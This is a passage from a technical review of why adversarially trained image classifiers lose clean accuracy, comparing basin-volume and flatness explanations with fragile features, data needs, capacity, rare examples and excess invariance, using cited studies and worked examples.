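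The method works only on tiny datasets. Coin flips would label 16 images from two classes all correctly once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 images once in about four billion. Chiang and colleagues therefore used between two and 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, with a LeNet of more than 10,000 weights. They found that guessed networks had test accuracy comparable to that of trained ones.

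That result depends on comparing only networks with similar training loss, after normalising the weights of each layer. In slides presenting the work, Chiang acknowledges that gradient descent "would perform much much better" without this restriction, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argue that the comparison also put gradient descent at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient become tiny as soon as the network fits the data. Training then nearly stops while the decision boundary is still close to the training images. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 pictures of handwritten 0s and 7s. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for gradient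 descent and 82.8% for guessing. With smaller, standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. Guessing did not benefit, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network leaves its classifications unchanged.

Peleg and Hein then started gradient descent from guessed networks that already fit every training image. Gradient descent nearly always moved to a network with better test accuracy. They conclude that, by volume, only a small fraction of the weights that fit the data generalise well. If they are right, gradient descent regularly finds solutions that are rare by volume, so a small volume alone would not prevent training from finding an accurate robust solution.

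Peleg and Hein also dispute the finding, reported by Chiang and colleagues, that guessed networks improve with width at a given normalised loss. They found the opposite trend when they normalised by how fast the network's output changes with its input. Average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation, barely changed with width for guessed networks but rose for trained ones. Extra depth hurt guessed networks and either hurt or did not help trained ones. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, guess and check generalises worse with width and better with depth.

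### Larger training sets

With more data, the results look better for the volume hypothesis. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. They call the logarithm of this volume "entropy". Across four tasks, the most common kinds of low-loss network generally matched or outperformed networks trained by gradient descent. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

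Pakman and colleagues tried to reconcile this with Peleg and Hein's result by varying the size of the training set. They used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so that volume is simply a count of weight settings. Their algorithm estimates g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. It walks at random through weight space, flipping a few weights at a time, and moves from (A, Q) to (A′, Q′) with probability

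> min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′))

After each step, the walk raises the estimate of g for its current combination of accuracies, which makes it less likely to return to that combination. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates give the combinations' relative volumes. The longest run took 645 hours.

The table compares the test accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent with the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training data. It covers the smallest of the three architectures on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures.

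| Training images | MNIST, most common | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, most common | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues found that the gap in accuracy usually shrank with more data. They compared three architectures on two datasets, using gradient descent with either the full dataset or small batches at each step. As the number of images rose from 30 to 300, the gap narrowed in all 12 comparisons. From 300 to 600, it widened in four of them. At 600 images, gradient descent was still ahead by 5 to 14 points.

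The accuracy gap on MNIST may also narrow partly because accuracy is approaching its ceiling. In the table, the typical MNIST solution makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's advantage grows by this measure. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. The evidence that volume, rather than the training method, increasingly determines accuracy as data grows is therefore only suggestive, and it comes from unusual networks and very small training sets.

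These studies also test different claims under the same name. Chiang and colleagues, as quoted by Scherlis and Belrose, attribute the bias of neural networks to "the volume disparity of different basins in the loss landscape". Pakman and colleagues ask whether most of the weights that fit the training data also give low test error. Fan and colleagues ask whether gradient descent favours solutions that take up a lot of volume, either in one large basin or in many small ones. If most of the weights that fit the training data give high test error, and training finds those weights, Fan's claim is true and Pakman's is false.

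Pakman and colleagues doubt that volume is a basic explanation. Whether a solution generalises well depends on the test data, so the training set alone cannot determine which regions of weight space generalise well. They prefer to start from simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions. If the correct function is simple, many weight settings will produce it, so it will occupy a large volume. This supports the by-product explanation, in which volume reflects complexity and has no separate effect on accuracy.

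None of this work used adversarial training. In the slides, Chiang does compare two decision boundaries, one with over 10,000 times the volume of the other, and asks whether volume bias makes image classifiers vulnerable to adversarial attack. Even if it does, that would not explain why robust networks misclassify clean images.

### More data gives smaller basins and better accuracy

The study by Fan and colleagues is the most useful here because it includes networks that have small basins and perform well. The researchers trained the same architecture on different fractions of a dataset, then compared the basins of all the resulting networks on the same loss surface.

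Networks trained on all 60,000 MNIST images had smaller basins than networks trained on only 60, when both were measured on the loss surface defined by those 60 images. Yet the networks with smaller basins were more accurate, reaching 97.7% test accuracy compared with 67.5%. The pattern held for other image datasets, for convolutional networks and for different training algorithms.

Accurate solutions to the 60-image problem therefore exist, but training on 60 images does not find them. Similarly, Peleg and Hein report that their narrowest network generalised much better when they trained it on 400 images, and those weights would have fit a smaller training set too. The missed-solution explanation requires this pattern, but in both cases training missed the better solution because it had too little data. With only 60 images, the training loss does not separate the good solution from the many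 bad ones that also fit.

Adding training data changes which basins are large. A solution that fits 60 images usually fails on thousands of others, so its basin shrinks or vanishes as those images are added to the training set. The basins of solutions from larger datasets shrink more slowly and end up as the largest ones left. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Fan and colleagues found that a network trained on a given dataset nearly always had a larger basin on that dataset's loss surface than networks trained on bigger datasets.

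They also measured each network on the surface it had trained on. The largest distance to the edge of the basin, r_max, followed a power law in the number of training examples D:

> r_max ∝ D^α

| Network and dataset | Exponent α | Change in r_max with ten times the data | Test accuracy with 0.1% of the data | Test accuracy with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | −0.184 | −34% | 67.5% | 97.7% |
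| Convolutional, MNIST | −0.085 | −18% | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | −0.339 | −54% | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | −0.234 | −42% | 23.0% | 75.5% |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | −0.375 | −58% | 63.9% | 88.2% |

The fully connected MNIST network has about 235,000 weights, so a tenfold increase in data shrinks its estimated basin volume by about 43,000 orders of magnitude, but its accuracy rises.

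The power law held over three orders of magnitude of data, but the exponents are sensitive to measurement choices. Lowering the loss threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 changed the first exponent from −0.184 to −0.265, and leaving out filter normalisation changed it to −0.086. The direction of the trend is therefore much more reliable than its steepness. Fan and colleagues also note that better architectures and training methods tend to have exponents closer to zero. They suggest this is because the loss surface of a well-suited network already resembles the one it would have with unlimited data, so extra examples change it less.

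Training on wrong labels also shrinks basins, and it lowers accuracy. Fan and colleagues added mislabelled examples to 6,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The networks still fit the original images but did worse on new ones, and their basins were smaller than those of normally trained networks. Adding as little as 3% made a visible difference, except with a few random seeds on CIFAR-10. Mislabelled data also shrank the basins more than the same amount of correctly labelled data did. Fan and colleagues suggest that most small basins contain bad networks and a few contain very good ones.

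### Exceptions, and training that seeks flat minima

The link between data and volume is less regular outside image classification. Fan and colleagues also trained networks to separate two intertwined spirals (the "swiss roll") and to do arithmetic modulo 97. On larger datasets in both tasks, training sometimes found a smaller basin than those of solutions from even more data, and there was no power law. The differences were no larger than those between random seeds. Fan and colleagues suggest that training may land in small basins because there are so many of them. The volume hypothesis would then still hold for total volume, but it would be very hard to test by measuring one basin at a time.

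In a contrived case, the basin even grew when more data was added. They trained a network on an MNIST sample that had more of some digits than others, and its basin was larger when measured on the whole sample than on a small balanced subset.

Modular arithmetic is the clearest counterexample to the idea that small basins generalise worse. The network was trained on about a third of the possible sums. It fit these early but kept failing on new ones, then suddenly learned to solve those too, a phenomenon known as grokking. Between epochs 500 and 5,000, the training loss hardly changed, the basin shrank steadily and test accuracy rose dramatically. Earlier work on grokking suggests this happens because the final network uses the cyclic structure of the problem. That rule is simple even if the weights that carry it out need to be precise, so width in weight space is a poor measure of simplicity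 in this case.

When the dataset stays fixed, however, larger basins tend to go with better networks. Fan and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights rather than the loss at the weights themselves. SAM led to larger basins and slightly better networks. On MNIST, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 67.8% with 60 images and from 97.7% to 97.8% with the full dataset. The gains were largest for the swiss roll with little data. Smaller batches had the same effect as SAM, consistent with Keskar and colleagues' earlier findings.

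| Change in training | Basin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| More correctly labelled images | Smaller | Much higher |
| Added wrong labels | Smaller | Lower |
| Longer training on modular arithmetic | Smaller | Much higher |
| Larger batches, same data | Smaller | Lower |
| SAM, same data | Larger | Slightly higher |

Adversarial training does not fit exactly into any of these rows. It most resembles adding correctly labelled images, since each attacked image keeps its true label. If that analogy holds, a smaller basin is no reason to expect lower accuracy. But attacked images are not samples of the clean images used to measure clean accuracy, so they may not improve it as extra photographs would. The method is also hard to extend to robust networks because, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, it is not equipped to handle networks that generalise well despite a high training loss.

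### Sharper networks that generalise better

Flatter minima are not always better, even when the dataset is fixed. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained several kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For each of ten random seeds, they trained a plain network and versions with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), data augmentation (random rotations and crops) or SAM, alone or in combination. All the versions for a given seed started from the same weights and were trained on the data in the same order.

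The regularised networks were often sharper than the plain ones and often had better test accuracy. Their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely, and they coped better with random or natural image corruptions such as noise, blurring and changes in contrast, which are much easier to resist than adversarial attacks. SAM itself often led to sharper solutions, the opposite of what its name suggests and of what Fan and colleagues found when they measured volume.

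Rescaling does not explain this, because Mason-Williams and colleagues relied mainly on two measures designed to be unaffected by it. One is the Fisher–Rao norm, which depends on how the loss changes when all the weights grow by the same factor. The other, relative flatness, is closely related to the relative sharpness κ in Walter and colleagues' bound.

They think sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. Their ring experiment supports this most clearly. As they moved the two rings together, both measures of sharpness rose, although every network classified every test point correctly. When they gave some points random labels, sharpness rose much more, by orders of magnitude for relative flatness, and test accuracy generally fell. A tight boundary seems to raise sharpness whether it separates the classes correctly or fits random labels.

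This is the by-product explanation in a different setting, but the extra sharpness could also come from lower confidence, without a more complex function. Both measures shrink towards zero as a network becomes certain about its training images. Weight decay and augmentation tend to make networks less certain, and so does moving two classes closer together for a fixed training time. Lower confidence could explain better agreement between confidence and accuracy too, since image classifiers are typically overconfident. Mason-Williams and colleagues have no separate measure of complexity for their image classifiers, so their experiments can't easily distinguish the two explanations.

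Their results help explain why researchers disagree about flatness. Among plain networks, flatter solutions had clearly smaller generalisation gaps. Among networks with both augmentation and SAM, flatter solutions had no such advantage. On average, the regularised networks were both sharper and better than the plain ones. Researchers would therefore conclude that flatness helps if they compared only plain networks, but that it hurts if they compared the group averages.

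### What small volume predicts

Small basin volume alone predicts almost nothing about accuracy. An MNIST network whose basin is 43,000 orders of magnitude smaller than another's could have trained on ten times as much data, or on wrong labels.

Basin volume predicts accuracy better when the networks have the same architecture, training data and loss, and fit the data about equally well. Among such networks, one with a smaller basin will probably be slightly less accurate, but even this prediction is unreliable. When Fan and colleagues trained 50 networks on the same data from different starting weights, the relationship between volume and accuracy was noisy and varied with the task and dataset size.

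A robust network and an ordinary one do not meet these conditions, because they train on different losses and usually fit their training images to different degrees. Even if we found that the robust network had the smaller basin, we could not use that to predict even the direction of the difference in clean accuracy. Volume could be more informative when comparing two robust networks with the same budget and data. If small basins generalise worse, the network with the larger basin should have the smaller clean generalisation gap.

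## What else could lower the accuracy of robust models?

Researchers have proposed at least five explanations for the lost accuracy that don't rely on basin volume. Robustness may rule out useful features, require more training examples, require larger networks, stop a network from learning from rare images, or make it ignore differences between images that matter. Several of these would also make the minima sharper, mostly by making the network less confident. Accuracy and basin volume could therefore fall together without either causing the other.

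### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Some patterns may help a network classify clean images but change too easily under attack. A robust network has to ignore them, which lowers its accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues prove that this happens for a simple kind of artificial data in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

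When d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, they can move the mean of the average to −0.03y, and its sign is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature hardly changes, so a classifier that uses it alone is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

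No classifier can avoid this problem. When y and the strong feature are both +1 and the attacker reverses the weak features, the input looks exactly like a clean one where y is −1 and the strong feature is wrong. A classifier must output +1 to be right on the attacked input but −1 to be right on the clean one. The attacked case is 19 times as common as the clean one (0.95 against 0.05), so each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers robust accuracy by 19 points.

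| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |

This limit applies to networks of any size and to any amount of training data.

The same data also show that lost accuracy and sharpness can have a common cause. A robust logistic regression that relies on the strong feature assigns a probability of about 0.95 to its answer on every clean input, so the confidence factor p(1 − p) is about 0.046. For a classifier that makes the best use of the weak features, the factor averages about 0.001. The inputs are the same for both, so the trace of the clean Hessian is about 45 times as large for the robust classifier. The robust classifier is sharper and less accurate because it discards the information in the weak features, and a larger basin would not restore that information.

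Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves a similar trade-off for linear transformers, simplified versions of the networks behind language models. They learn each new task from labelled examples in their input, without changing their weights. The two classes have normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The best ordinary classifier weights the features by Σ⁻¹μ, and the best robust one by

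> (Σ + τI)⁻¹ μ

where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the budget. Dividing by the variance favours features that are weak but reliable, and τ reduces that preference.

For example, suppose one feature has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04. An ℓ2 budget of 1.11 then corresponds to τ = 1.

| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
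|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary | (2, 12.5) | 99.9% | 12% |
| Best robust | (1, 0.48) | 98.7% | 84% |

If both features had the same variance, the two formulas would give weights in the same direction, and robustness would not lower accuracy. Kumano proves that when the variances differ, the trade-off can persist even with unlimited training tasks and examples. The number τ also penalizes long weight vectors. As in logistic regression, this penalty can lower confidence and raise the raw Hessian eigenvalues of the clean loss.

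Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with standard softmax attention so that they could tell apart pairs of image classes not seen in training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference no larger than the spread between runs.

### Do fragile features matter in real images?

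Tsipras and colleagues found some of the same behaviour in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave them none. They also made an ordinary classifier fairly robust by training it only on the more informative pixels. Adding the other pixels back raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness. This is good evidence for the mechanism in a linear model, but a deep network builds its own features, so it may have a better way to become robust than ignoring weakly correlated pixels.

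Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that no such conflict exists in standard image datasets. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between a test image and a training image of a different class was 0.220, about seven times the usual budget of 0.031. The smallest distances in MNIST, SVHN and a subset of ImageNet were also more than twice the budget, after they excluded a few duplicate or very noisy images.

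If every pair of classes is at least 2ε apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. An attack can move an image at most ε from its own class, which leaves it at least ε from every other class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods, not the data.

But the distance measurements don't rule out the feature explanation, because a sample of Tsipras's artificial data would also look perfectly separated, even though no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new examples of that data. In a sample of 50,000, the closest pair with different labels would typically differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, about 70 times the attacker's budget, because random points in thousands of dimensions are nearly always far apart. Yang and colleagues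 correctly object that the full distribution is not separated, since normal distributions overlap, but we can't tell from a finite set of photographs whether the distribution of real images overlaps in the same way.

Human vision is better evidence that robust classifiers exist, since tiny changes to a photograph rarely fool people. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks also use patterns that people ignore.

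Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, question whether adversarial training removes whole features. They prove that for certain artificial data, ordinary training adds a small, dense mixture of many patterns to each neuron's weights. The mixture hardly affects clean images, but an attacker can exploit it. Adversarial training removes the mixture, leaving the network nearly perfect on both clean and attacked inputs. In real networks too, most neurons' weights pointed in nearly the same direction before and after adversarial training. But the clean accuracy of their ResNet-34 was above 80% before adversarial training and above 65% after it. The theory does not include such a drop, so it does not explain why robust models are less accurate on clean images.

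### Too few training examples

Robust classifiers may exist but need more training data than researchers have. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) gives the standard model of this, which again uses two normal distributions with opposite means. With a suitable noise level, one labelled example is enough for good clean accuracy. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) summarises the result for robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, which requires a number of examples that grows at least as fast as √d.

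Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of +1 or −1 times the label and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A classifier can use a single training example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. Most of each weight is noise, but the errors largely cancel on a clean input, and the classifier is more than 99.9% accurate. An attacker who moves each feature by 0.3 can exploit all of those errors at once, which lowers accuracy to about 19%. Averaging 25 such examples cuts the noise in the weights fivefold and raises accuracy under the same attack to nearly 100%.

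Kumano finds the same kind of gap for linear transformers. They need one example to come within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error in ordinary prediction, but on the order of √d examples to do so in robust prediction.

These results explain low robust accuracy but not the loss of clean accuracy, because in both cases a single example is enough for good clean accuracy. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) address that loss for linear regression in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. They prove that adding perturbed examples to the training set can raise the error on clean inputs, even if every added label is correct and some linear predictor makes no errors on clean or perturbed inputs.

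For example, suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₃, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with answer 1. The shortest weight vector that fits it is (0, 0, 1), which wrongly ignores x₁. If x₁ has a variance of 1, the mean squared error is 1. Adding a perturbed input, (1, 1, 1), with its correct answer, 2, changes the shortest weights that fit the data to (½, ½, 1), because either x₁ or x₂ could explain the change in the answer. If x₂ has a variance of 9, the error rises to 2.5. Additional ordinary examples would resolve the ambiguity. Raghunathan and colleagues also prove that robust self-training, which uses extra unlabelled inputs, improves robustness in this noiseless setting without raising the clean error.

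This explanation resembles the missed-solution idea but has a different implication for volume. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives an example with two classes in a plane, spaced so that exactly one line can withstand an attack of size r. Many lines separate the clean classes, and finding the robust one requires training points near the edges of both. Robust solutions fill far less volume than solutions that separate the clean classes, but the robust line is also perfectly accurate. If lack of data is the problem, adding data should restore accuracy. It would probably also make basins smaller, as it did in Fan and colleagues' experiments with ordinary networks.

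*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learning problems where a robust classifier exists and there is enough data to identify it, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find it. These algorithms learn only from averages over the data, as many common methods do. Training can therefore miss an accurate robust solution because finding it takes too much computation, rather than because its volume is small.

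### Networks that are too simple

Mądry and colleagues noticed early on that robust training benefits from larger networks. Nakkiran argued in 2019 that robustness conflicts with simplicity, and that accuracy falls because the available classifiers are too simple. As Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, report, Nakkiran showed that for one particular problem every linear classifier satisfies

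> robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive γ. As the clean error approaches zero, the robust error must approach 100%.

Allen-Zhu and Li show why a nonlinear network can do better. In their data, each image combines a few patterns from a large dictionary, and its label depends on a weighted sum of the patterns' strengths. Suppose the dictionary has 10,000 patterns and an image contains 100 of them, each with a strength of +0.1 or −0.1. If each weight is +1 or −1, the sum typically has a magnitude of about 1. A linear classifier adds up all 10,000 weighted strengths, so an attack of ℓ2 length 0.03, spread evenly over every pattern, can shift its sum by 3, which is enough to reverse almost every answer.

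A network with ReLU units can first discard any strength below 0.05. The attack is too weak to push an absent pattern past this threshold, so it can affect only the 100 patterns that are present and shifts the sum by at most 0.3. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials and simplified networks with fixed features cannot resist such attacks, although they can all classify clean images well.

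Robustness can also require a more complicated decision boundary. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) describes points on a grid, with one class at positions such as (1, 1) and (2, 2) and the other at positions such as (1, 2) and (2, 3). A straight diagonal line and a staircase-shaped boundary both classify every clean point correctly, but the line passes about 0.35 from each point, while the staircase can stay 0.5 away.

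The staircase might require more precisely set weights, which would make the minimum sharper without affecting accuracy, consistent with the by-product explanation. However, Sanyal and colleagues warn that a jagged boundary is not always a complex one. The staircase comes from a simple rule that depends only on whether the two coordinates of the nearest grid point add up to an even number. Their family of robust classifiers has a slightly lower VC dimension, a standard measure of a family's complexity, than the family of straight lines.

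If classifiers can be arbitrarily complex, the clean accuracy lost to robustness vanishes as the perturbation budget ε shrinks. Morris and colleagues compare the best robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest possible clean errors. For the regions that the two classifiers assign to a class, they measure the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any point in one region lies from the other region. This distance is at most of order √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and at most of order ε if it is smooth. The effect on the error rate should be smaller still, because both labels are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary. Moving the boundary by a small distance h therefore adds clean errors only of order h².

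This result gives little guidance about image classifiers. The constant in the smooth case grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, so even a small budget can allow a large shift. The theorem is therefore consistent with Tsipras's example, where shifting each of 10,000 features by a tiny 0.06 is decisive. The version for finite data requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) training examples, where C is between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 dimensions and a budget of ε = 8/255, that is at least 10^6,900 examples.

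Real networks sometimes have enough capacity to fit their training images. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of clean training images and about 93% of attacked ones, but its clean test accuracy was only 83.51%, compared with 93.81% for an ordinary network. Being too small to fit the training set doesn't explain that lower accuracy, though a larger network might learn a function that works better on new images. Networks that fail to fit attacked images continue to make uncertain predictions on them, so for those networks limited capacity would produce both errors and a sharper adversarial loss surface.

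### Rare and mislabelled images

Sanyal and colleagues propose that robust networks avoid memorising unusual training images. Some of these images have wrong labels, and ignoring them helps robustness. Others are correctly labelled but rare, such as a dog in an odd pose, and test sets often contain similar pictures. A network that ignores the rare images too will misclassify some clean test images. Sanyal and colleagues found both mislabelled and rare images among the training images that robust networks misclassified.

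They also prove that fitting wrong labels can destroy robustness. Suppose all images fall into 100 equally common clusters, each with a radius of ρ and a single true class, and 1% of training labels are wrong. With about 76,000 training examples, there is at least a 95% chance that every cluster contains a mislabelled example. In that case, every new image lies within 2ρ of a mislabelled training image. A classifier that fits the whole training set is therefore vulnerable everywhere to attacks of that size, even if it classifies almost every clean image correctly. Adversarial training penalizes this vulnerability, so it should discourage fitting such labels.

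However, Yang and colleagues' network failed to fit only 0.16% of clean training images, or about 80 out of 50,000. It can't have left many rare images unfitted, so this explanation does not account for its ten-point drop in accuracy.

The explanation might still work if the network memorises rare images without learning anything useful from them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) find evidence for this in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They first show that attacks on a linear classifier increase the difficulty of hard examples more than that of easy ones. For example, if an attack reduces every margin by 1, the probability assigned to the wrong class rises from 0.27 to 0.50 for a hard example with a margin of 1, but only from 0.02 to 0.05 for an easy one with a margin of 4.

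Lee and colleagues then trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tracked the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest training images. After the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, the adversarially trained network began to fit the hard images, while its accuracy on the easy ones did not change. Its robust test accuracy fell quickly, whereas test accuracy under ordinary training fell only slightly. Removing hard images from adversarial training improved robust accuracy, which supports the idea that the network was memorising them. These results mainly concern robust accuracy, so they are less direct evidence about clean errors.

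The timing matches the sharpening that Xu and Zhang observed after a similar cut in the learning rate. Memorising hard images could therefore sharpen the minimum and harm generalisation at the same time, much as wrong labels did in Fan and colleagues' experiments. Before the cut, the hard images would instead contribute to sharpness because the network is still unsure about them.

### More invariance than the classes require

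Adversarial training may also push the decision boundary farther from the training images than robustness requires. Suppose a picture of a dog and the nearest picture of a cat are 3ε apart. Robustness only requires the boundary to stay at least ε from each. If training pushes it to 3.5ε from the dog, the network will classify the cat as a dog even without an attack. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that larger perturbation budgets give more images excess margin, especially images near the boundary.

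Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli introduced a method in 2022 to limit the excess. As *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes it, the method creates a "helper" example by moving an image twice as far as the attack did:

> helper = x + 2 (attacked x − x)

A network trained only on clean images guides what the robust network learns from a helper example. The robust network must therefore keep its answer under perturbations within the budget but can change it under larger ones. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (Hameed and Buesser, 2022) added helper examples to several methods for reducing robust overfitting and raised clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy.

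In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether all the invariance is necessary. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and identified the correctly classified images that an attack a tenth as large could cause the network to misclassify. They then weakened the training attacks on these images to that smaller size, or removed them. Robustness hardly changed, and the weaker attacks improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

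Clean accuracy rose while robustness stayed about the same, which is strong evidence that part of the accuracy loss is avoidable. The reason is less clear. Wang and colleagues suggest that full-strength attacks on images near the boundary act as noise and make the boundary needlessly complicated. The weaker attacks might also help by making those images easier to fit, which would be consistent with Lee and colleagues' account of hard examples.

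Excess invariance would probably sharpen the loss as well. If a network's scores can change only slowly as an image changes, the network cannot be very confident about an image close to another class. Requiring less invariance around those images might both raise clean accuracy and flatten the minimum. Someone who saw only these two results could wrongly conclude that the flatter minimum had improved the accuracy.

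### Does high accuracy require steep boundaries?

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* that the trade-off arises because a network becomes more accurate by making its loss steeper in certain directions. They inserted rows and columns of constant-valued pixels into CIFAR-10 images and trained a ResNet-18 normally on the enlarged images. Clean accuracy rose from 90.47% to 95.63%. PGD attacks mostly changed the added pixels, and resetting those pixels to their original values after the attack raised accuracy on the attacked images from 0% to 88.11%.

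These directions are in image space, not weight space, so their steepness is not direct evidence about basin volume. The 88.11% also does not measure robustness, because the attacker did not know that the pixels would be reset. An informed attacker would change only the original pixels. The experiment does not show much of a trade-off either, because accuracy under PGD was already 0.07% before the researchers added any pixels.

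Their other tests suggest that the gain in accuracy does not require the steep directions. When they enlarged the images by a factor of two, clean accuracy still reached 95.13%, but resetting the added pixels restored only 0.01% accuracy under PGD, so the attack must have succeeded through the original pixels. A simpler explanation for the gain is that the network's first layer moves across the image two pixels at a time, which discards detail from a small image. Enlarging the image would have helped the baseline network keep that detail if it had the same first layer.

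## Is the accuracy lost in fitting or in generalising?

Robust networks can lose clean accuracy in two ways. Some misclassify many of the clean images they trained on. Others fit their training images perfectly but do worse than ordinary networks on new ones. A network can also move from the first problem to the second during training, with little change in its clean test accuracy. This makes the distinction less decisive, but it still weakens the idea that robust networks generalise badly because their basins are small.

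### The clean generalisation gap

A network's clean test accuracy equals its clean training accuracy minus its clean generalisation gap. A robust network's lower test accuracy must therefore come from lower training accuracy, a wider gap, or both. If small basins make networks generalise badly, a larger perturbation budget should widen the gap while clean training accuracy stays about the same.

Sanyal and colleagues report training and test accuracy for three ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and two trained against ℓ2 attacks. They don't name the dataset in their table, but it is almost certainly CIFAR-10, because they also describe a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.25.

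| Budget ε | Clean training accuracy | Clean test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98% | 95.25% | 4.73 |
| 0.25 | 97.23% | 92.77% | 4.46 |
| 1 | 86.03% | 81.62% | 4.41 |

As the budget rises from 0 to 1, test accuracy falls by 13.63 points and training accuracy by 13.95, so the gap between them narrows slightly. By this measure, all the lost accuracy comes from worse fitting. The most robust network misclassifies about 7,000 of the 50,000 clean training images, compared with about ten for the ordinary network.

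This is evidence against the worse-generalisation explanation, which predicts a wider gap. It is consistent with the missed-solution explanation, because a network that misses the accurate robust solutions may well end up at a solution that fits its training images poorly. It is also consistent with the by-product explanation, since something unrelated to volume could be preventing a good fit.

However, the gap is an imperfect measure of how well a network generalises. Suppose 10% of images are unusual, and an ordinary network memorises all the unusual training images but gets only half of the unusual test images right. It scores 100% on the training set and 95% on the test set. A robust network that learns nothing from unusual images scores 90% on both, so its gap is zero, although it handles typical images no better. By this reasoning, a network that fails to fit 14% of its training images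 should have a smaller gap than an ordinary one. The gap in the table hardly shrank, so the robust network may generalise somewhat worse than the ordinary one.

A network can also fail to fit a training image without losing test accuracy. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images, an adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, and 994 of those had random labels. CIFAR-10 has some wrong labels as well, but probably far fewer than 7,000.

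### Networks that fit everything and still lose accuracy

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) describes a CIFAR-10 network with the opposite pattern. It classified every training image correctly, with or without an attack, but its accuracy on clean test images was 87.3%. An ordinary network that also fit every clean training image reached 95.2%, so all 7.9 points of lost accuracy came from worse generalisation. The adversarially trained network of Yang and colleagues also lost accuracy this way.

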